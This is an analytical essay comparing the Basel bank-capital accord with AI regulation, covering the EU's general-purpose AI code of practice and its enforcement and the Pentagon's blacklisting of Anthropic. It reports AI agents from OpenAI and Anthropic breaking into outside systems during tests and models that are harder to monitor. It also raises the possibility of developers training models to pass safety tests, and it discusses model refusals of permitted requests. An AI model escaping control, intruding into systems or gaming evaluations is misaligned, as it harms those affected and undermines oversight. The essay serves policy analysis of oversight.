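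An explicit threat of exclusion therefore achieved less against money laundering than an implied one did on bank capital. Simmons explains this by arguing that a bank gains from a reputation for safety, since other banks hesitate to deal with one that might fail. This explanation fits Japan less well than the countries that copied the accord later. If copying had been attractive from the start, the talks would not have needed outside pressure. Simmons argues that copying is rewarded only once the dominant centre has chosen a clear standard, and accepts, like Gruber, that smaller countries might have preferred that it had never chosen one.

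### How far the rules spread

Countries that had no part in writing the accord soon adopted it. In a survey that Simmons cites, all 129 countries questioned had capital requirements by 1994, and 92% reported using risk weights like Basel's. According to Quillin, more than 100 countries had implemented the accord by the late 1990s, without an enforcement mechanism or a systematic political campaign. The governor of Australia's central bank said in 1995 that banks in countries that did not follow risked "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions". *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds that banks and regulators in poorer countries adopt international standards for similar reasons, to impress foreign investors and regulators.

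Some countries had less choice about adopting the rules. After the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia moved towards the 8% ratio, at an estimated cost of nearly 15% of its annual output, while it was seeking help from the IMF. Simmons considers market pressure far more important overall than the IMF's conditions, but a government in a banking crisis had poor alternatives to adoption under either kind of pressure.

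Adopting the standard on paper also doesn't prove that a country enforces it. Simmons allows that the survey figures may be exaggerated, and Quillin writes that regulators everywhere "want to be seen to be enforcing" the standard. A regulator can appear to enforce it by copying the ratio into its rules, then letting banks understate their bad loans. Foreign investors might take a long time to notice that the acceptance was only nominal.

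A shared ratio should at least have reduced duplicated work among supervisors. The accord applied to a whole banking group, including its subsidiaries, so a foreign supervisor could start from the figure the home supervisor already had. National choices limited this benefit. For example, countries could choose between two methods for some contracts and set their own weights for loans to local governments.

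The accord probably did not make competition fair. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute that also published Oatley's article, claims that regulators, bankers and academics broadly agree that it did not. This is an assertion by an opponent of such rules, but there are good reasons to believe it. The committee did not address tax differences, though it admitted that they could distort comparisons between countries. According to Oatley, German authorities later delayed proposals to revise the accord because they wanted to protect advantages that the original gave German banks.

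### Meeting the ratio without reducing the risk

Because every ordinary company loan had the same weight, a loan to a struggling start-up required no more capital than one to a very safe corporation. The start-up paid more interest, so a bank could replace safe borrowers with risky ones, earn more, and report the same capital ratio.

Banks could also package loans into securities and sell them. Suppose half of the imaginary bank's $400 million in company loans are safe, with expected losses of 0.5% a year, and the other half are risky, with expected losses of 3%. The bank expects to lose $7 million a year. If it sells $70 million of the safe loans for cash, the capital it needs falls by 12% and it meets the 8% requirement. Its expected losses fall by only 5%, to $6.65 million, and the company loans it keeps are riskier on average. Oatley cites a Federal Reserve estimate that securities used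 in this way came to more than 25% of the total assets of the ten largest American banks, and nearly half in several cases.

The rules left another gap in their treatment of promises to lend. A bank that promised a company $100 million for more than a year needed $4 million of capital, but a promise for a year or less needed none. A bank could avoid the $4 million requirement by promising the money for 364 days and then renewing, which would leave it with much the same obligation.

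These gaps mattered more because supervisors focused so heavily on one number. *From Basel to bailouts* (2015) argues that before Basel, most European countries had successfully combined many tools, including limits on lending, rules on cash reserves and close personal supervision. The accord shifted attention to capital and credit risk. Regulators saw the faults but found them hard to correct, because each revision reopened the argument over whose banks would pay. Oatley recommends agreeing internationally on broad aims and letting each country change its detailed rules when banks find a way around them.

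### Where the comparison with AI fails

At a summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, in June 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar arrangement for AI, with an American-led standards body that would work with other democracies. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026) recommends accepting the idea and cites Basel as a model because national regulators enforced its rules. But it wrongly dates the Basel Committee to the years after the 2008 financial crisis. The committee has existed since 1974. It took fourteen years to produce its first capital standard, and its members were already supervising banks when it began.

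AI has no established supervisor comparable to a central bank, which could use its existing powers to examine a commercial bank's books if it doubted the bank's capital ratio. The G7 could set up a standards body fairly quickly, but each government would still need inspectors with the legal right to see unreleased models and the skill to judge them.

Inspectors of AI models would also have no agreed quantity to measure. Bankers argued about what counted as capital, but once they had a definition, two accountants with the same books could reach nearly the same ratio. Two teams testing the same AI model may disagree about whether it is dangerous, and a model that fails a test today may pass it tomorrow with a better prompt. Even if inspectors agreed on a score, developers could manipulate it, as banks did with their capital ratios, by training a model to do well on the test without making it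 safer.

The rewards for copying a standard may also differ between banking and AI. A bank's trading partners lose money if it fails, so they have reason to prefer a well-capitalised one. A customer of an AI developer gets the full benefit of a more capable model but bears only a tiny part of the risk of a catastrophe. Customers may well reward a certificate that a model is secure and reliable, which would help such a standard spread as the capital rules did. A duty to delay powerful models looks more like the rules on money laundering, because each developer gains by breaking it.

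## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union is building the kind of supervisor that AI lacks. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, had about 125 staff in October 2026 (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). The office enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, a 2024 EU law. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU therefore uses access to its large market to press developers, much as New York and London did with foreign banks. It also offers developers a voluntary code of practice, but those that don't sign must still comply with the law.

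### A voluntary way to meet a compulsory duty

Article 53 of the Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build the model into their products what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. According to the news site Arab48 (2026), the developer of such a model must also test it (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. An open licence can excuse a developer from some of the documentation, but not if the model has systemic risk.

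The Act presumes that a model has such advanced capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days.

The code has three chapters. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) sets out measures for preparing documentation, sharing the relevant parts, and keeping the records accurate and secure. The copyright chapter helps developers write the policy that Article 53 requires. These two chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models have systemic risk.

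A signatory can show that it obeys the law by following the code, and the AI Office then concentrates on checking that it follows the code. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own measures, for instance with a gap analysis against the code, so it must study the code anyway. The European Commission's *General FAQ* warns that such companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories get a say in how the code works in practice, through a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. They can withdraw at any time, and a revised version binds them only if they sign it. This gives them some of the protection that NATO's smaller armies lacked when the Americans changed their ammunition.

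These benefits are modest. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. The European Commission also promised signatories a lenient first year, in which it would treat unfinished work as a sign of good faith rather than a breach. But the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, so a company that refused to sign lost little by missing this leniency.

### From risk tiers to a release decision

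*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. A signatory first writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers. The signatory must define the tiers by measurable model capabilities and describe the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The frontier safety policies that Mengesha compared have much the same design.

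Before releasing a model, the signatory goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the risks. Four are always on the list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could happen, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
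3. It compares the results with its tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Suppose a developer has a tier for models that can break into company networks without human help, and its new model falls just short of that tier in tests. Testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do, so a developer that applied the margin properly would probably treat the tier as reached. It would then have to restrict access or add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

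However, each company defines its own risk tiers and assesses its own model, so two signatories can reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. This is as if the Basel accord had set one formula for calculating banks' capital ratios but let each bank choose its own minimum.

The main check on these judgements is the Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. The developer uses the report to justify its decision and give its test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. The developer must also include any available reports from independent evaluators who tested the model, or explain why it used none. It generally updates the Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models.

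The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. It has two days if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly could report a breach months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

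The code exempts a signatory from protecting a model against theft if someone has published the weights of a more capable one. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.) A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But one company's open release can therefore lower its competitors' security duties.

The chapter reduces some duplicated work by letting signatories reuse assessments that still apply and share test methods. The law itself reduces more by making a single office responsible for these models. A developer can therefore send one Model Report to Brussels instead of up to 27 to national authorities, though American auditors may still want a different one.

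### How the text changed

The Commission began the drafting in July 2024 and put thirteen independent experts in charge. More than 1,400 people took part, from companies, universities, campaign groups, copyright owners and governments. They sent over 1,600 written submissions and attended 40 workshops. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, just over three weeks before the duties took effect.

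According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, large technology companies and the heads of some European firms criticised the drafting and asked for more time to comply. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, while the final safety chapter has ten. The experts also dropped performance indicators during drafting. Having fewer commitments doesn't necessarily make the code weaker, because drafters can merge two into one. The final text still forbids signatories from releasing models whose risks they find unacceptable.

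Google's reaction suggests that industry got some of what it wanted. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, although he still feared that the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe. But Google was about to sign the code, so it had reason to present the text as improved, and Walker's remark doesn't show whose lobbying led to which change.

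### Who signed and who did not

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, according to the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, bringing the total to 22. Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, had counted about 26 on 1 August 2025. The Commission's list doesn't show whether the missing companies withdrew, merged or closed. Many of the remaining signatories are small firms that have no models with systemic risk, so the most demanding chapter doesn't apply to them.

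Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties, included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the European companies that build on it. DeepSeek and the other main Chinese developers are not on the list of signatories either, but their reasons are less clear.

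Exposure to the European market does not explain this split. Meta has hundreds of millions of users in Europe and must obey the Act whether or not it signs the code. Market exposure gives a company a reason to comply with the law, but the company gains little from signing except less paperwork and more certainty about what the AI Office will accept.

The open release of model weights explains more. Meta's main models at the time had published weights, as DeepSeek's did. The safety chapter requires safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by further training, and these are much harder to build when attackers have the weights. The chapter may also require a developer to withdraw a model, but the developer can't take back downloaded copies. Still, Mistral and IBM also publish weights, and both signed the whole code.

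Signing also took less work for developers that already had similar policies, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did before the code existed. But Meta had published a policy on catastrophic risks in February 2025 and still refused to sign. The simplest explanation may be that refusing had so few consequences that a company with a strong dislike of European regulation could act on it. This is hard to test because only one prominent refusal was explained in public.

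xAI's choice is more surprising. Contrary to what the two basic games suggest, it accepted the chapter that can hold back a model and turned down the ones on documentation and copyright. Those chapters involve more than a choice of format, because they can expose or restrict what a company uses to train its models. Under the safety chapter, xAI still sets its own tiers.

Signing the code doesn't show whether a company changed its conduct. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the third draft with what leading companies had already committed to or were doing voluntarily. That provides a baseline, but evidence of what signatories did later is harder to get, because companies send their full Model Reports to the AI Office and the public sees at most a summary.

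### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents from developers, test their models, order changes and impose fines. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer.

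Even the maximum fine would do little to slow a race. For a company worth twenty times its annual turnover, 3% of turnover is 0.15% of its value. At the 2.7% a month that Gan's model implied, this fine would offset a head start of less than two days. Exclusion from the European market would matter far more, offsetting a head start of about seven months if Europe accounted for a fifth of the company's value. But the EU relies heavily on American software, as AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) points out, so shutting out a leading American model would hurt European businesses too. Developers may therefore doubt the threat of exclusion, as the French doubted Dulles's threat.

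The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or joined informal talks with the office about compliance. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* instead gives more than 30 as the total for safety and copyright together. Arab48 adds that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

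The Commission at first withheld the names, but in October it confirmed that it had written to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and later that month Anthropic had disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Commission officials said both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the AI Office decided the documents they had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

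Uuk reports that the Commission had asked both companies for more details by late November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

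Any proceedings could depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including one of its lead negotiators on the Act, say the rules don't apply to research, testing or development. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission would not apply them to the test phase, but said the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

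OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, which commits signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The Commission insists that the code adds no duties to those in the Act. If a court reads the Act narrowly, however, signatories will have promised more than the law requires, which would lend some support to Kaplan's complaint.

So far, there is no sign that the Commission has punished anyone for refusing to sign. Mondaq's account suggests that it chose the 30 or so companies because of missing summaries and their absence from the talks, both of which could also be true of a signatory. The only companies it has publicly named as under investigation are signatories, so signing hasn't protected OpenAI or Anthropic. When Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, listed incidents in which developers had lost control of agents, she included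 Meta and Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission may still have sent Meta more questions in private, as its guidance warned.

### Objections from Washington and the delayed duties

Most of the developers that the AI Office supervises are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July 2026, he said the EU was "robbing" American firms and would face heavy consequences, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its new enforcement powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind their letter, expected the first three to six months to influence enforcement for years.

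The United States can also obstruct European supervision without a trade dispute. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, and an EU official admitted this could happen again. The AI Office can threaten to keep an untested model out of Europe, but doing so wouldn't help it find out whether the model is dangerous.

The EU has postponed part of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. The dates in the table come from the Commission and from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

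| Rules | Date | Delayed by the Omnibus? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | No |
| The same duties for models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No |
| High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Yes |
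| Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | No, the Omnibus added it |

The delay to the high-risk rules is weak evidence that American pressure worked. Those rules apply to thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers, and European executives had also asked for more time. The duties that fall most heavily on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their original dates. If American objections had been decisive, the Commission would more likely have postponed those duties first.

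### Has the code spread beyond Europe?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules become worldwide standards. Companies that sell in Europe must follow EU rules there, and they often follow them everywhere, without any treaty, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested soon after the code's publication that its safety chapter might shape what people expect of frontier developers worldwide, but there is still little evidence for this.

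The argument is strongest for testing. A developer that sells the same model in Europe and America needs to test it for bioweapons risks only once, and a safeguard built into the model protects users in both places. But a company can launch in America first and finish the European paperwork later. It can also confine other practices to Europe. For example, a signatory can send its Model Reports and incident reports to the AI Office without giving any other government the same information.

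Timing also undermines the claim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used danger thresholds before the code existed, so the code cannot be why they use them in the United States. If anything, the EU seems to have borrowed much of the code's method from American companies and London-based Google DeepMind.

Better evidence would be a practice a company adopted only after July 2025, attributed to the code, and applied to a model it didn't sell in Europe. No major signatory seems to have documented such a case. The summer's break-ins show that signing had not given either developer reliable control of its agents during testing, but they aren't conclusive, since a company can follow a procedure and still have an accident.

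## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

While the European Union presses developers to add safeguards, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used its contracts to press its AI suppliers to drop their own restrictions. It told them to accept a common term that lets the military use their models for anything the law permits. Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, and the department shut it out of military contracts. Several of Anthropic's competitors accepted the term.

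### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won contracts with the same ceiling, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Of the four companies' models, only Claude was running on the military's classified networks, through a partnership with the software company Palantir.

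In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the dispute that followed. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

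In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that it and its contractors be free to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

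From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Lin describes the negotiations as consistently respectful, but both sides were blunter in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

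Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

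At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the military and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, but they never reached one. On 9 March Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington.

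A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help the department switch. Anthropic's outside option was therefore to lose the contract and keep the rest of its business. Hegseth's order threatened to remove that option, much as the robber in Moe's example removed the victim's option of walking on with the wallet.

### Who decides what the military may do

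The department's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, and courts can intervene if the government breaks the law. If a supplier such as Anthropic can forbid a lawful use, a private company that nobody elected gains influence over military policy, and that influence grows as the military comes to depend on its product. Surveillance law may be out of date, but on this view Congress should fix it instead of leaving suppliers to do so through contracts.

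The department also has practical reasons for wanting no exceptions. People can disagree about what counts as mass surveillance or full autonomy, and Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that, according to officials, the military could not argue with a supplier over individual uses. A commander facing a swarm of attacking drones would also have no time to ask for an exception. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one.

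A model may refuse an instruction because of how its developer trained it. Claude had already refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A refusal during a battle could lead to deaths, and nobody can inspect a model closely enough to rule out a refusal. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses.

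Anthropic replies that its limits were narrow. Amodei said they concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making" and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He defended the limit on lethal weapons by saying that Claude was not reliable enough to control them and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by saying that the law did not anticipate AI. An official may lawfully look up a few records about one person, but a model could combine millions of records into profiles of most of the population.

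The court record also weakens the fear that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. The military runs a fixed copy of Claude. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the copy or shut it off, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The health researchers had been using the commercial version, which refuses more requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. In March Michael warned the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but he dropped the claim a week later.

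This evidence doesn't rule out refusals that come from training, because nobody has to trigger them. But an "any lawful use" clause wouldn't prevent them, since signing a contract doesn't retrain the model. The remedy is to test the model thoroughly or choose another. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind. The argument about accountability is stronger because it doesn't depend on how Claude works. It justifies refusing to buy from Anthropic, but not punishing companies that use Claude for work unrelated to the military.

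Anthropic relied on a contract because it had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions. It also could not directly observe what the military did with Claude, though people who spoke to Axios disagreed about how much it could see. The department could probably have signed the contract and then broken its terms without Anthropic finding out. That would have been easier than refusing openly, so the refusal suggests that the department cared about the precedent or took its contracts seriously.

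The two sides still disagree about how broad the restrictions were. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. Lin found that Anthropic had been willing to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's commercial terms, which the department never had to accept.

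### Why both court rulings can stand

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March while the San Francisco case continued. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of managing the military's AI supply during a war. The two courts' final rulings split the same way.

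| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes, it violated the Constitution | No, the error was harmless |

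One designation could fail and the other survive because the first law refers to an "adversary" and the second to "any person". Congress passed the first law in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The second law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit majority took this to include arranging or controlling how a product works, whatever the motive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, ordinary safety training can count as a risk if it might make a model refuse an order. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, referred to AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

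Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she thought the second law required malicious intent too. The majority didn't dispute Lin's view that Anthropic had no such intent.

The courts disagreed about whether the department had retaliated against Anthropic. Both were judging the same events, so the wording of the laws doesn't explain that disagreement. Lin pointed out that the department had praised Claude and given Anthropic a high security clearance while the restrictions were in force. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he declared it a threat. The D.C. Circuit majority, however, concluded that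 the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority. He tied the designation to the clause two days before Amodei publicly refused, which suggests that signing would have spared Anthropic. Michael's memo supports Lin, as does the government's later argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of its contract. Hegseth probably wanted both to get the clause and to punish a critic. If the clause was the only reason for the designation, other suppliers can criticise the department freely as long as they sign, but if Anthropic's criticism was also a reason, they have to be careful about what they say while negotiating.

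Neither court can overrule the other, so both orders remain in force. Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's directive that military contractors end all business with Anthropic, but it doesn't require the department to use Claude. The D.C. Circuit's order lets the department keep Claude out of its own contracts. According to Mondaq, a contractor may still use Claude in unrelated commercial work or its back office, and must remove it from military work only when a contracting officer directs it to in writing. By 19 October the department still had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply its ban broadly, according to Steptoe's lawyers.

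On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, for Law360). The court had not decided as of 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number on which to base a forecast.

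### What it cost to replace Claude

Nobody seems to have published a figure for the cost of replacing Claude. Before the break, a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the migration was nearly complete. A department spokesperson has since told MeriTalk that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products, eight months after the designation. Michael gave CNBC a narrower answer on 20 November, saying that the department was not using Claude for war or supply chain activities.

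Much of the work of switching only replaced something the military already had. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get its security clearance. Other suppliers' models had to pass security checks too, and contractors that had built Claude into their products had to redesign them. The disruption also reached civilian work, where one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration.

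The department gained a wider choice of suppliers. Michael said the department had learned that relying on any one partner was irresponsible. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET, told DefenseScoop that having several models lets military users compare their speed and accuracy. But the department could have had these benefits by adding suppliers while keeping Claude, so they don't make up for removing it.

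Anthropic's losses are harder to establish because the estimates come from the company. It told Lin that, if all the restrictions took effect, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. By September it said the designation had already cost it billions. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that no court has confirmed this figure. Lin's injunction had suspended the broadest restrictions since March, so the earlier forecast doesn't show what Anthropic actually lost.

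Anthropic still grew quickly. The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* reported that its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to about $900 billion around the start of May. Its shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, above the offer price of $83, but fell back towards that price the next morning. Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, but the designation did not severely damage its business.

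Anthropic could easily afford to lose the military contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.3% of the $30 billion in annual revenue that The Next Web reported. The serious threat was that Hegseth's order might force thousands of other companies to choose between Claude and military work, but Lin blocked that part of the order.

Anthropic also had much more bargaining power than a developer with an ordinary model would have had, because the government wanted to use Mythos. Anthropic announced the model in April, and it is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Lin cites press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 1 May Michael still called Anthropic a supply chain risk but described Mythos as "a separate national security moment".

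### What the other developers signed

The department was negotiating with Anthropic's rivals before the break. An administration official told Axios that one company had accepted "all lawful use" at every classification level, and another source identified it as xAI. OpenAI and Google had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified work but had not agreed on terms for classified networks. One official acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for the other talks.

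OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break on 27 February. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". Google signed a classified agreement in the last week of April. On 1 May the department announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the start-up Reflection and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. Martin counts these seven companies, and DefenseScoop adds Oracle as an eighth.

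The Next Web concluded that none of the seven had kept the restrictions Anthropic wanted. OpenAI disagrees, and said in July that its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first two limits are almost the same as Anthropic's.

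OpenAI's limits are compatible with a "lawful operational use" clause if they only repeat what the law or department policy already prohibits, but then they add little. If they go further, the department accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had refused from Anthropic, and the obstacle with Anthropic must have been something else, such as who would interpret the limits or how openly Anthropic had criticised the government. OpenAI's short public description doesn't show which is true. It is even less clear what safeguards, if any, Google and xAI obtained.

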